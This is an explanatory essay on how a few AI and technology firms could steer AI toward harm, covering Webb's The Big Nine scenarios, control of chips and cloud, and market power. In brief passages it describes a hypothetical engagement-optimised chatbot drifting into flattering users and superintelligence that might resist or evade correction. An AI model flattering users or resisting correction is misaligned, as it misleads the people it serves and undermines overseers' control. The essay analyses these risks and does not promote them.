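# How a few large technology firms could steer AI toward harm: the scenarios and the evidence

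## The firms and what it means for them to steer AI

A few technology companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems or own the chips and data centres that these systems need. Several writers argue that these firms decide how AI develops for everyone else, and that the firms' incentives or leaders could turn the technology toward grave harm. They disagree about what the harm would be. Some worry that a few companies could dominate the economy. Others fear that a company's leaders could take political power, or that firms racing one another will build AI systems none of them can control.

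The best-known statement of the claim is *The Big Nine* (2019), by the futurist Amy Webb. She argued that nine firms were building AI to suit their shareholders or the Chinese state, while the people whose data the systems used had no say.

### Webb's nine firms and the firms of 2026

Six of Webb's nine companies are American (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Apple) and three are Chinese (Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent). She calls the two groups the G-MAFIA and the BAT, after the companies' initials. According to the Science News review *Nine companies are steering the future of artificial intelligence*, she thinks market forces govern the G-MAFIA, while the will of the Chinese government governs the BAT.

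Webb's list is now seven years old and needs revising. At the end of 2026 there are about fifteen leading AI firms, and only six of them were on it. The leading firms are the few that build frontier models or own the chips and data centres behind them. An AI model is the trained program at the core of an AI system, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

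| Firm | On Webb's list? | Main holdings in AI, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Gemini models, its own chips, cloud computing |
| Microsoft | Yes | Azure cloud, the Copilot assistant, its own MAI models |
| Amazon | Yes | AWS cloud, Trainium chips, Nova and Ergo models |
| Meta | Yes, as Facebook | Muse models, social networks, smart glasses |
| OpenAI | No | GPT models, ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | No | Claude models |
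| SpaceX's xAI | No | Grok models |
| Nvidia | No | The chips on which most of the industry depends |
| Alibaba | Yes | Qwen models, cloud computing, its own chips |
| Tencent | Yes | Hy models, cloud computing, the WeChat app |
| ByteDance | No | Image and language models, the TikTok app |
| DeepSeek | No | DeepSeek models |
| Moonshot | No | Kimi models |
| Zhipu | No | GLM models |
| Xiaomi | No | MiMo models, phones |

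Any such list involves judgement, and the order of the firms depends on who measures them. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models on a fixed set of tasks, gave Anthropic and OpenAI the top five places in late October, with Google next. A month later, Google held the first three places in a ranking based on blind user votes, followed by Meta and Anthropic, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Moonshot and Alibaba were the highest-ranked Chinese firms there, about twenty places down. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia belong on the list mainly because of what they own and rent out.

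IBM, Apple and Baidu are no longer among the leaders. The evidence is clearest for Apple, which announced in January 2026 that its future models would be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) attributes the agreement to delays in Apple's own plans, including a more personal version of its assistant Siri. IBM and Baidu are both absent from *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), in which three economists at the Bank for International Settlements map 20 global AI giants by market value and breadth of activity. That map favours large firms, though, and still includes Apple while leaving out DeepSeek and Moonshot. Baidu also continues to build models and released a new one in November 2026 (Global Times, *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips amid intensive roll-out*).

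Among the newcomers, Nvidia made graphics processors for video games, and the design turned out to suit AI. OpenAI and Anthropic specialised in models and drew on larger companies for money and computing. Those companies included two of Webb's firms, Microsoft and Amazon, which the start-ups now outrank in models. According to Gambacorta and Shreeti, also economists at the Bank for International Settlements, Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI required the start-up to rely exclusively on Microsoft's cloud, and Amazon attached a similar condition to its investment in Anthropic.

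In China, DeepSeek grew from a start-up into a major firm in little more than a year. It took no outside investment until June 2026, then raised about 150 billion yuan by October. Most of that money was for its own data centres, chips and the design of a chip to run its models, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*. Xiaomi entered AI from the phone business. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compared the recent entry of three Chinese firms from other parts of the tech industry to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash deciding to train language models from scratch.

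### The layers of the industry

A firm can be powerful in AI without building a well-known model, because the industry has layers and each depends on the one below. Control means something different at each of the five layers that Frost and colleagues identify: computing hardware, data-centre infrastructure, data, models and applications.

Chips are the bottom layer of AI. Training a model, which means adjusting it on large amounts of data, and running it afterwards both require processors that can perform thousands of calculations at once. This processing power is called "compute". A dominant chip maker can decide which customers get scarce hardware first and at what price. Nvidia has a further hold on its customers because its chips come with CUDA, the industry-standard software platform, and a customer who leaves must also rework its software. Nvidia itself depends on specialists such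 as TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and SK Hynix, the Korean maker of memory chips. Several of Nvidia's biggest customers now design their own chips. Google sells its chips to outside customers, and Alibaba says it is training its next model on hardware from its chip subsidiary.

A lack of chips can delay an AI company's releases. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the Chinese company Zhipu pushed back its releases because it had less access to advanced processors, after the US government tightened the rules on renting them to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. In that case a government, rather than a chip maker, restricted access.

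Most companies that use AI rent data-centre capacity from a cloud provider, usually Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which sets the terms on which they can train, store and run their models. According to Gambacorta and Shreeti, these providers keep customers by charging fees for moving data out, using proprietary software that does not transfer to other clouds, and bundling the cloud with other services. Exclusive contracts like the one between Microsoft and OpenAI go further by tying a model builder's growth to a single provider.

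Control over data is less concentrated than control over the other layers. Developers trained early models largely on text that anyone could collect. As that supply runs short, the advantage shifts to companies with private stores of user data. Gambacorta and Shreeti give the examples of Google with Gmail, Meta with Facebook and Microsoft with LinkedIn. A company with such data can decide whether others may train on it, and can widen its own access by changing its terms of service.

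Most of the argument about steering concerns the model layer. The company that trains a model chooses what it learns, which requests it refuses, how it handles contested subjects, and who may use it and when. How much of that control the company keeps after release depends on how it releases the model. OpenAI and Anthropic run their leading models on servers they control or rent and can alter or withdraw them at any time. Moonshot, DeepSeek and others publish open-weight models, which means they release the parameters (the numbers set by training), and anyone with enough hardware can then run and modify the model. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) points out that "open source" in AI usually means only that the parameters are published. A company that publishes them gives up control over how the model is used, but the choices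 it made in training stay in the model until someone changes them.

The top layer consists of applications, such as chatbots, coding assistants, office software and smart glasses. A firm that runs an application controls what the user sees first, which settings apply by default and what information goes back to the company. This control matters more with AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, because a user who hands over a task also hands over many small decisions.

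Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and a few others work across most or all of these layers. Gambacorta and Shreeti call the result a "cloud-model-data loop", in which a firm with its own data centres and user data can train better models, the models attract more users, and the users supply data to train the next models. Anthropic and OpenAI started at the top of the stack and are now expanding into chips and data centres through partnerships and investment deals.

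### Three senses of steering

Steering AI means deciding which systems to build, whom they serve, what they tell people and how fast they advance. Writers on the subject use the term in three senses, and much of their disagreement comes from switching between senses.

Incentives can lead a firm to steer AI toward harm without any plan or ill will. Suppose that a company earns more the longer people talk to its chatbot. Its engineers test two versions, find that the more flattering one holds users longer, and release it. If they repeat this every month for a few years, the company ends up with a chatbot that flatters its users, though nobody decided to build one. Gambacorta and Shreeti raise the general concern that when a few firms dominate AI, they have an outsized influence on the direction of innovation, and what is profitable for them may differ from what is good for society. The pressure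 can also come from a state, as Webb believes it does for the three Chinese firms on her list.

Most people take steering to mean a deliberate choice, in which someone in charge decides that a system will favour a candidate, serve one government and refuse another, or stay under the company's control. Whether selfish or well meant, the choice is deliberate because a person made it and could have chosen otherwise. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned of this danger in his own industry. In a January 2026 essay, after discussing authoritarian governments, he wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). A month later, Fortune (2026) reported his unease that so much power had gathered in a few companies "almost overnight, almost by accident".

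A company may also build a system and then fail to control it. Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what the people responsible for it intend. If alignment fails in a weak system, the result is a faulty product. The writers who worry most are concerned about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, because it might resist or evade correction. "Steering" describes this case poorly, since the firm's decisions about speed and care affect the outcome but the firm does not choose it.

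The three can overlap. Commercial pressure may push a company to release a system before it understands it, and shareholders may reward the same moves that serve a leader's political ambitions. The three are still worth distinguishing, because a fact can bear on one and not another. Webb thinks that well-intentioned people lead the nine companies. If she is right, there is somewhat less reason to worry about deliberate harm, but this doesn't weaken her own argument, which rests on incentives, and it has little bearing on whether a well-meaning laboratory can control what it makes.

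### Market concentration and power concentration

Market concentration exists when a few sellers account for most of the sales in a market. Economists measure it from market shares, and the result depends on which market they look at. For example, in *The geography of AI firms*, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) count 1,246 companies that produce AI goods or services in 32 economies, but most of those companies do not make advanced chips or train frontier models.

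Power concentration means that one person or a small group can impose its will on everyone else. A company can hold nearly all of a market and still be far from having that kind of power if courts can break it up, its staff can refuse orders and the government can take away its licences. But a laboratory with modest sales might hold dangerous power if its AI system were far ahead of all others and it kept that system for its own use.

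Nikolas Guggenberger, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes a similar distinction in the Los Angeles Times. He grants that building AI takes capital and scale, but he distinguishes scale from industrial concentration, and both from the concentration of power among a few executives. He believes all three are now present. In his view, five men effectively control the development of frontier AI: Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. He links the two kinds of concentration through an old argument for markets, that they spread decisions over many people and so lower the stakes of any one person's mistake.

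The resignation of a sixth man, Jensen Huang, prompted him to write, and it shows that one kind of power can end while the other continues. Huang had led Nvidia for 33 years when he resigned on 12 November 2026. The finance chief, Colette Kress, took over as interim head (Observer, *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings*, 2026). Huang lost his personal power over the company's decisions, but Nvidia kept its place in the chip market that day, and its customers still needed its processors.

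### The positions in outline

Much of the writing on these dangers consists of scenarios, which are detailed stories of one possible future. They help readers examine causes and choices, but they are not predictions. Some end in lock-in, a state of affairs that nobody can undo for a very long time. One of them centers on an AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate seizure of state power in which AI replaces the human supporters that a coup used to need. The table shows who does what in each scenario and includes the view of those who think the firms face tighter limits.

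| Position | Who acts | Mechanism | Harm | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb's *The Big Nine* | Nine firms, three of them under the Chinese government | Commercial and political interests come before the public's | People lose their say over the systems that shape their lives | No; she thinks the firms' leaders mean well |
| Market power | Dominant firms | Control of chips, cloud, models and access to customers | Dependence on a few suppliers, who keep most of the gains | The profit is; the wider harm mostly is not |
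| Seizure of political power | A company's leaders, or a small group with their help | An AI-enabled coup, or a slower takeover by similar means | Rule by a few, perhaps with lock-in | Yes |
| Rivalry and loss of control | Firms that each fear falling behind | Speed wins out over care, and alignment fails | AI systems that no one can correct or stop | No |
| Limits on the firms | Competitors, governments and slow-moving customers | Rivalry, law and gradual adoption hold the firms back | Less than the other accounts expect | Does not apply |

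## Amy Webb's The Big Nine and its three scenarios

Amy Webb teaches strategic foresight at New York University's Stern School of Business and founded the Future Today Institute, a forecasting firm. *The Big Nine* came out in March 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, when most people encountered AI through voice assistants, search engines or predictive text. Webb describes the book as a call to arms. It opens with a history of how the nine firms came to control AI, then follows three possible futures over fifty years, and ends with a plan for changing course.

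### Speed, sameness and small losses

Webb traces the danger to the people the companies have to satisfy. The six American firms answer to investors. In PBS's *Author Amy Webb on Her New Book, "The Big Nine"* (2019), she said that shareholders had less and less patience, which left the firms no time to model risks, build in safeguards or test systems in isolation before release. As an example, she cited an earnings call at which Google had to disclose its research spending, which was large enough to narrow margins elsewhere in the business and alarmed investors. She added that the US government no longer paid for basic research on a large scale, so the companies had no other source of money for slow, careful work.

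The three Chinese firms cannot operate without going along with the government's plans, and President Xi Jinping has committed China to leading the world in AI by 2030. Webb said in HuffPost UK's *Is The Answer To Facebook Google Amazon, More Facebook Google Amazon?* that the Chinese companies also had great ambitions and good ideas but were "beholden to the government". She thinks the companies in both countries put speed before safety because somebody above them demands it. She called this a systemic problem and said she did not believe the people in charge were trying to harm anyone.

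Webb is also concerned about who builds AI systems. She describes the people who work in AI as "tribes" in North America and China, whose members attended the same universities and are affluent, highly educated and mostly male. They have to decide what a system should count as a good result, and they will tend to choose what seems good to people like themselves. In GZERO Media's *Big Brother is Watching You*, she gave the example of a Google image search for "CEO", which returned a long run of white men. The first woman in the results was a Barbie doll. Users then clicked on the pictures they were shown, and those clicks counted as evidence that the results were good. Webb also cites Word2vec, a Google program that learns from text how words relate to one another, which produced the analogy "father is to doctor as mother is to nurse".

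These examples support a weaker claim than the one Webb makes. The bias came from the photographs and text used to train the systems. A more varied group of engineers would have started with much the same material, though they might have noticed the problem sooner. Webb acknowledged in the same interview that Google noticed the image results and tried to correct them.

Webb expects the harm to arrive gradually. In a passage quoted by the review site Mal Warwick on Books, she compares it to "a gradual series of paper cuts" and says that no single event will mark when the technology goes bad. Her examples are small. Her husband once answered a text message with the suggested reply "That's great!", a phrase he had never written to her in ten years of marriage. In WPR's *Futurist Says 'Our Best Futures Never Come Fully Formed, Or Automatically'*, she imagined a refrigerator that stays shut when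 its owner wants a beer because the owner has already reached the day's calorie limit. Each device makes a defensible choice for its user, and over the years people get used to obeying. She told PBS that living through generations of such a transition from freedom to control would in a way be worse than a single bomb.

Webb's scenarios depend on the personal data record, an invention that did not exist in 2019. It is a single file that combines a person's purchases, location, social contacts, school grades, health and legal history. Webb saw early versions of it in the email addresses people use to log in to the large firms' services. Whoever holds the complete record can decide what that person may do, so much of the difference between her good and bad futures depends on whether the person or the company owns it.

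### What the scenarios are meant to do

Webb says that nobody can calculate how technology and daily life will interact over fifty years, because there are too many variables. Instead, she writes scenarios based on patent filings, policy briefings and interviews, and sorts them by the quality of the decisions people make now. In the optimistic scenario, people make the best possible decisions, though she says this does not make the resulting world wonderful. In the pragmatic one, they see the evidence but keep things as they are. In the catastrophic one, they see the same evidence and make the worst possible decisions.

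Some reviewers blurred these definitions. Science News, for example, described the worst case as the one in which the firms carry on with business as usual, but Webb defines that as the middle case. She warns that business as usual is enough for the United States to lose its independence, and that the final disaster would take worse choices.

### The optimistic scenario

The good future begins in 2023, when Google, Microsoft and other AI companies join democratic governments in a coalition that declares AI a public good, according to VentureBeat's *Amy Webb's The Big Nine predicts the impact of AI* (2019). Federal research funding grows so large that the companies no longer need to rush products out to please shareholders. The United States adopts a national strategy, and the coalition becomes the Global Alliance on Intelligence Augmentation, or GAIA, which sets common standards for AI development.

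Under those standards, the companies' systems work with one another, and individuals own their data records and can withdraw a company's access at any time. As a result, cities use AI to run better and to resettle people displaced by climate change, and IBM helps eliminate the common cold.

China stays outside GAIA at first and loses influence. ProSPER, a group at Washington University in St. Louis whose book club read *The Big Nine* in 2022, gives the fullest summary of how one event leads to the next. In its account, China's economy becomes unstable and the government has to give up its authoritarian programme to join. When AI is close to becoming smarter than people, GAIA and the nine firms limit how fast a system can improve itself and keep humans involved in its decisions.

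This scenario depends heavily on China changing course. Limits on self-improvement protect nobody if a rival power ignores them, so GAIA has to include China before superintelligence arrives. Webb has an economic crisis lead the authoritarian state to open up, but a government in that position could also tighten control.

### The pragmatic scenario

In the middle future, GAIA never forms and Washington still has no strategy. The American firms compete for government money and treat safety as an afterthought. Each keeps its customers inside its own products, so a person whose data record sits with one company has trouble using a hospital, bank or airline that belongs to another company's system. Mergers reduce the choice further. Waves of middle managers, creative workers and labourers lose their jobs to automation, and the profits go to investors and the best paid.

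Meanwhile, China extends its control over southern Africa and parts of Asia, so its economy no longer depends on the West. It also strengthens its army with devices that connect soldiers' brains to machines. The American firms have never properly secured their AI systems, and China uses the weaknesses to break into Western devices. In Webb's account, household lights go off at random and smart glasses stop working. People blame Google, Apple and Amazon for faulty products until security experts discover that the failures are connected. By 2069, the United States has become what Webb calls the "Digitally Occupied States of America", where China can control banks, transport, health care, light switches and refrigerators.

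### The catastrophic scenario

Webb's worst scenario begins in the United States, where the big technology firms build their own version of a social credit score, a rating that rewards approved behaviour and punishes the rest. The ratings become a digital caste system. People's standing depends on "being our best selves", a standard that a few programmers set long ago based on their own taste for ketogenic food, midday yoga and regular visits to the chiropractor. Someone who skips the weekly infrared sauna is recorded as noncompliant.

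The government and the military fail to form long-term partnerships with the firms. China takes control of Latin America, becomes the leading AI power and shuts the West out of its systems. American medicine comes to rely on tiny AI-controlled robots that are injected into the body and extend people's lives. The world's population passes ten billion while climate change reduces the land and resources available to feed it. China decides that its survival depends on taking what is left. It builds a superintelligence, in Webb's words, "to exterminate the populations of America and our allies". The system kills people through flaws in the robots they carry, in what Webb describes as a slow and unstoppable process.

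Published accounts differ on some of these details. Mal Warwick on Books puts the caste system in the pragmatic scenario, ProSPER puts it in the catastrophic one, and VentureBeat describes it in a passage that covers both. It fits better in the catastrophic scenario, because Warwick himself places the passage about programmers deciding what it means to be one's best self there, and that passage describes a caste system at work. The separate household systems that cause trouble in the pragmatic scenario are a milder version of the same thing. Accounts also differ on the weapon, which Business Post's *A tech expert's dire warnings of a bleak dystopian future* calls a virus. ProSPER's version explains more, since it connects the killing to the medical robots introduced earlier in the story.

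In both of the darker scenarios, the American firms compete, cut corners and leave their systems open to attack, but the Chinese state commits the worst acts. The firms are to blame for negligence rather than hostility, which fits Webb's view that incentives are the problem.

### Which future Webb expected

Webb thought the optimistic scenario possible but unlikely. It required countries to coordinate and accept short-term losses, but she saw each going its own way. The OECD, the European Union, Canada and India were drafting separate principles for AI, while China was, in her view, highly coordinated. She told PBS that the likely future lay somewhere between the pragmatic and catastrophic scenarios, with less choice, more consolidation and constant nudging. She told HuffPost UK that the catastrophic version was "looking more and more plausible", particularly because of American antagonism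 toward China.

That answer fits poorly with the book's own emphasis. If hostility between the two countries makes catastrophe more likely, a story in which China exterminates Americans could increase that hostility. Webb would presumably reply that she wrote the scenario to change the path, as she told PBS when discussing readers whom the early drafts had frightened.

### "Our best hope"

Although Webb describes how the firms could lead to disaster, she asks readers to strengthen them. "The Big Nine aren't the villains in this story," she writes, and calls them "our best hope for the future". In an extract published by NYU Stern, she urges the public to "empower and embolden" the companies because, she argues, they cannot resist pressure from Wall Street and Beijing on their own.

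Webb blames impatient investors for the haste and expects long-term funding to reduce it, so she wants the US government to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI and basic research. She also wants AI kept "boxed in" until researchers know that its benefits outweigh the risks or have found a way to reduce them. Her other proposals include GAIA, ethics teaching for people who train in AI, a revived Office of Technology Assessment to advise Congress, and data records that belong to individuals and work across companies. In the GZERO Media interview, she suggested that firms pay people a fraction of a penny each time their data changes hands. She thought this would satisfy would-be regulators at little cost to the firms.

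She is much less keen on regulation. She asked HuffPost UK how a company like Google could operate under a dozen different sets of rules, and she called American regulation punitive. She preferred economic incentives that let the firms keep making money while rewarding long-term planning and openness about data. KQED's *Amy Webb Warns Against Leaving AI in the Hands of Big Tech* nonetheless introduced her as someone who argues that AI should be regulated. GAIA may explain the confusion, because an alliance that limits how fast AI may improve itself is in effect a regulator.

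In the same HuffPost UK interview, Webb said that the companies "are not going to self police", so she offers them incentives. But an incentive works only if it is worth more than what a firm gains by racing ahead, and a voluntary alliance has no obvious way to deal with a member that decides it isn't. ProSPER's readers noticed a related difficulty with Webb's comparison of AI to public goods such as clean air and roads, which is that governments regulate both.

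### What reviewers objected to

The interviewer for HuffPost UK thought that Webb had put too much faith in the companies and too little in everyone outside the two superpowers. In the introduction, the interviewer complained that readers who were neither American nor Chinese could only pick a side, and added that American firms had themselves worked with the Chinese government. Apple, for example, had agreed to store its Chinese customers' iCloud data with a state-owned company.

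Webb answered part of this. She doubted that any technology could do away with nation states, and said that authoritarian rule had been the norm for most of history, with American-style democracy as the anomaly. She also said that everyone had to work together. But in her optimistic scenario, according to ProSPER, the United States, Canada, Western Europe and Japan lead GAIA, and the leadership includes no country from the Global South. The group found this hard to reconcile with Webb's complaint that too narrow a set of people designs AI. It also objected to her suggestion, in the same scenario, that American universities could pressure Beijing by banning Chinese students.

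Webb conceded that her trust in the firms "may seem a bit Pollyanna-ish", but said that she had spent a lot of time with people who work at them and that profit was not the only motive for them or their leaders. In her account, they were working on self-driving cars partly to reduce road deaths, and on health care partly to reach people who had none. When the interviewer replied that a society might do better to invest in mass transit and free public health care, she answered "I don't know" and returned to the subject of incentives. The objection deserved a fuller answer. Its point is that even a company with good intentions will choose the version of a public benefit that it can sell, which is close to Webb's own argument about investors.

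ProSPER's most telling criticism is that the society in Webb's good future, where nearly everyone hands over everything to a few firms, looks much like the Chinese system she condemns. People in that future could withdraw their data but seldom do, because they have learned to trust the companies. Ian Bremmer, the political analyst who interviewed Webb for GZERO Media, suggested that what was happening in the United States was very similar to what was happening in China. Webb agreed, saying that the American version was "just not as codified". She had also imagined Amazon becoming the default supplier for poorer households and Apple for richer ones, with privacy as something people pay for. She agreed with Bremmer that this would entrench inequality.

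Some reviewers liked the book as a warning but doubted its details or its use to ordinary readers. VentureBeat thought parts of the worst case read like science fiction. Science News found the forecasts "unsettlingly plausible" but the call to action perfunctory, with advice such as reading the companies' terms of service. It said readers might feel like extras in a film about tech giants and world leaders. Warwick, who admired the book, could not imagine Donald Trump agreeing to anything like GAIA.

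VentureBeat also complained that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent hardly appear in the scenarios, in which the Chinese government takes nearly all the actions. Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* (2018), published six months earlier, gives Chinese companies a larger part. Lee, a venture capitalist who had worked for Apple and Microsoft, argued that progress in AI now depended less on new ideas than on applying known methods with large amounts of data and many engineers. He thought this suited China, which had aggressive start-ups, looser rules on data and a government eager to help. His chief worry was the loss of jobs. Webb and Lee agreed that China would be formidable, but Lee credited competition among its companies, while Webb described those companies as acting in line with Beijing. Many Chinese newcomers have since overtaken Baidu, which seems closer to Lee's account.

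### The social credit system

Webb relies heavily on China's social credit system in *The Big Nine*. It is her evidence of what a government can do with AI, the product she expects China to export, and the model for the American caste system in her worst-case scenario. *China and the AI Edge*, an extract from the book, describes a national score that determines who can get a loan, who can travel and where people's children go to school.

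Her most detailed example is the city of Rongcheng, where 740,000 adults each start with 1,000 points. They can earn 30 points for a heroic act and lose 5 for running a red light. Their totals determine their grades, which range from A+++ to D. People with an A can borrow a public bicycle free for 90 minutes, while those with a C may have to pay a deposit. In Shanghai, she writes, cameras and microphones are used to identify drivers who honk too much, who are then fined through Tencent's WeChat app and have their names and photographs shown on nearby billboards. She told WPR that 17 million people had been unable to buy plane tickets in about a year because their scores were too low.

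Her evidence doesn't show that a national score existed. Rongcheng is one city, and she told PBS that the technology was being tested in "a couple of provinces". Zhima Credit, a rating run by Alibaba, looked at what customers bought and who their friends were, but she concedes that Alibaba had never said it was part of the government's system. It is also unclear how much of this needed AI. She told WPR that people earned points for good deeds that a neighbour or co-worker reported, a method that would work on paper.

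The claim about plane tickets gives the wrong reason for the travel bans. Chinese courts kept a national blacklist of people who had failed to obey a judgment, most often by not paying a debt, and those people could not buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains. A court ruling, not a traffic violation, put them on the list. China had no single score for every citizen when Webb wrote. The 17 million figure also counted blocked purchases, so one person could be counted many times.

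The Chinese state is still intrusive. Webb also describes the Police Cloud, a police database that tracks ethnic minorities, people with mental illness and people who have criticised the government. Although it isn't a scoring system, it is stronger evidence for her fears than the bicycles of Rongcheng. But China had no finished scoring system, which weakens two steps in her scenarios. It could sell other governments cameras and software, but not a complete system for scoring citizens. And when the American firms in her worst case build a scoring system that governs every part of life, they are copying something China had not built.

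### The book in 2026

Seven of the fifty years the scenarios cover have passed. Webb did not offer them as predictions, so a missed date does not refute her, but comparing their early steps with what has happened shows how well she judged the direction of events. VentureBeat's review highlighted several early steps that can now be checked.

| Step in the scenarios | Where it belongs | Position at the end of 2026 |
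|---|---|---|
| AI firms and democratic governments form a coalition in 2023 and declare AI a public good | Optimistic | No such coalition formed |
| Apple and Amazon create a shared operating system, "Applezon", in the 2020s | The darker scenarios | Has not happened; Apple chose Google as its AI partner |
| Chief AI officers run large corporations | The darker scenarios | The job exists, but chief executives still run the leading AI firms |
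| Amazon owns low-income public housing | The darker scenarios | Has not happened |

Webb's choice of firms has held up only partly. Six of the nine still lead, a respectable result in a fast-moving industry, but she left out Nvidia and OpenAI, which already existed. She told GZERO Media that she excluded the Chinese company Huawei because it made components that fitted into the system, while the nine had most of the patents, the political influence, the best talent and their own chips. That standard would also exclude a chip supplier, which helps to explain why Nvidia is missing. Nvidia's later hold on the industry suggests that the standard was wrong.

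The rise of OpenAI and Anthropic also complicates Webb's account of incentives. She thought quarterly pressure from public shareholders was the main cause of haste in the United States, but neither company grew under that pressure. If firms like these also rush, shareholder pressure cannot be the whole explanation, and public research money might not slow them down.

The book was too confident about China. Webb wrote in 2019 that China was "dangerously far ahead of the West" in AI for warfare, and she expected it to shut Western countries out of its technology. In late 2026, users still ranked the best Chinese models well below the leading American ones, and DeepSeek and Moonshot publish open-weight models that the West can use. In the clearest recent case of one side shutting out the other, American chip rules have delayed Zhipu's releases. Military AI is harder to judge from outside, and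 it is too early to test her estimate that AI could add 28 percent to China's economy by 2035.

Webb's argument about small losses of control has held up better than her predicted dates. In 2019, she worried about suggested replies in text messages. AI agents now write the whole message, choose whom to send it to and carry out the task it describes, and their makers set the defaults. The spread of this technology doesn't show whether people have grown more passive as a result. Webb has kept to the theme. Her outlook for 2026, which she discussed in Masters of Scale's *Amy Webb on the deep AI shifts that will reshape our lives*, includes a trend she calls "emotional outsourcing".

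## The view that market power is the source of harm

Webb asked the public to strengthen the leading AI firms so that they could stand up to investors and governments. Other critics think the firms' strength is the danger. In their view, a company that owns the chips, data centres and software other people depend on can do serious harm with today's AI, even if its leaders do not want political power.

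Some of these critics regard warnings about powerful AI as a distraction. In *When the AI Bubble Bursts, Big Tech Will Be Scarier Than Ever*, Blakeley (2026) argues that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei talk up the risks of their own models because doing so adds to the hype, and because people who fear the technology ask fewer questions about the companies that control it.

### The AI Now Institute's case

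The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, made the best-known version of the argument in *Artificial Power* (2025), which claims that AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech".

The claim rests on a reading of the field's history. Around 2012, researchers found that known methods worked much better with more data and computing power. The large technology firms already had both, and they quickly hired the people who knew how to use them. Their laboratories became dominant at the main research conferences. The institute concludes that researchers came to treat bigger models as better partly because this suited the firms that could afford them. It therefore thinks people should ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful.

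The evidence of harm for this view comes from older and more ordinary systems than ChatGPT, such as programs that help to decide who gets a loan, a job or bail. The people affected often cannot see these programs, opt out of them or appeal. But this evidence concerns the organisations that use AI more than those that build it. A welfare office with a faulty scoring program does the same damage whether it bought the program from Microsoft or from a company with ten employees. Concentration among the builders matters only if it makes such uses more common or harder to refuse.

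The institute also describes the firms' power as inflated and open to challenge, because AI lacked a steady source of income and had no profitable uses in sight. The claim about income is out of date. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026). Profit is still in doubt. *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, reports that the company disclosed a net loss of $80.7 billion when it filed to go public.

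### From ownership to control

The most important mechanism in the AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* is dependence on cloud providers. Its chapter on who gains from the AI boom describes how Microsoft gave OpenAI computing power at a fraction of the usual price. In return, OpenAI agreed to spend billions on Microsoft's cloud and give Microsoft a fifth of its revenue.

The institute expects cloud providers to profit whatever happens to the cost of AI. If computing stays scarce, they control the supply. If models become cheaper to run, customers use them more, and the providers serve each request at lower cost. When DeepSeek's efficient model alarmed investors in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17 percent in a day, while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. One day's trading is weak evidence, but Bloomberg Opinion reached a similar conclusion in October 2026. Amazon, Microsoft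 and Alphabet can earn money whether a business chooses Claude, an old version of ChatGPT or a cheap open-weight model from China, while OpenAI and Anthropic cannot.

Bundling means selling or giving away one product together with another that the customer already has. In the 1990s, Microsoft gave away a web browser with Windows and ruined Netscape, which had been selling one. More recently, Google added AI features to its office software for business customers and raised the price. In a note introducing Noah Smith's *The AI Bust Scenario That No One Is Talking About* (2025), the economist Brad DeLong predicted that Google, Facebook, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft would go further and give away good-enough AI rather than let OpenAI or anyone else become a platform on their scale. Customers would benefit from the free product at first, but they would be harmed later if the rival disappeared and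 the survivors had less reason to improve their products or keep them cheap.

A large firm can also absorb a rival without formally buying it, by paying to license the start-up's technology and hiring its leaders. This can spare the firm a review by the competition authorities. Microsoft did this with Inflection in 2024 for $650 million, according to Mint's *Meta’s Manus purchase fits a pattern of global AI industry consolidation* (2026). Google followed with Character.AI for $2.7 billion, and Nvidia made a $20 billion arrangement with the chip start-up Groq in December 2025. The start-up may remain a separate company after such a deal, but it is unlikely to threaten the larger firm again.

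Companies that control infrastructure also influence which products exist. Ramzanali and Wheeler argue in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* (2026) that AI's future depends on the applications people build on models, in medicine, education and elsewhere. A provider that sells both applications and access to its model can see which of its customers' ideas succeed, copy them and charge those customers more.

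### Machines that replace workers

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, trace this last point much further back in history in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that technology has no fixed direction and that the people who pay for it choose what it does, often favoring machines that replace workers over machines that make workers more valuable.

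Economists have usually expected new technology to raise wages because it raises productivity. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that this confuses average productivity with marginal productivity. Average productivity is total output divided by the number of workers. Marginal productivity is the extra output from hiring one more worker, and it is what gives an employer a reason to hire.

Suppose a call centre has 100 employees who each answer 100 calls a day. It installs a chatbot that takes 8,000 of the 10,000 daily calls, and it keeps 20 employees to answer the rest. The centre now handles 500 calls per employee, a fivefold rise, but one more employee would still answer only 100. The company has no new reason to compete for staff by paying more. If it had instead bought software that helped each person answer 150 calls, every employee would have become more valuable, and with enough demand the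 company would have wanted more of them.

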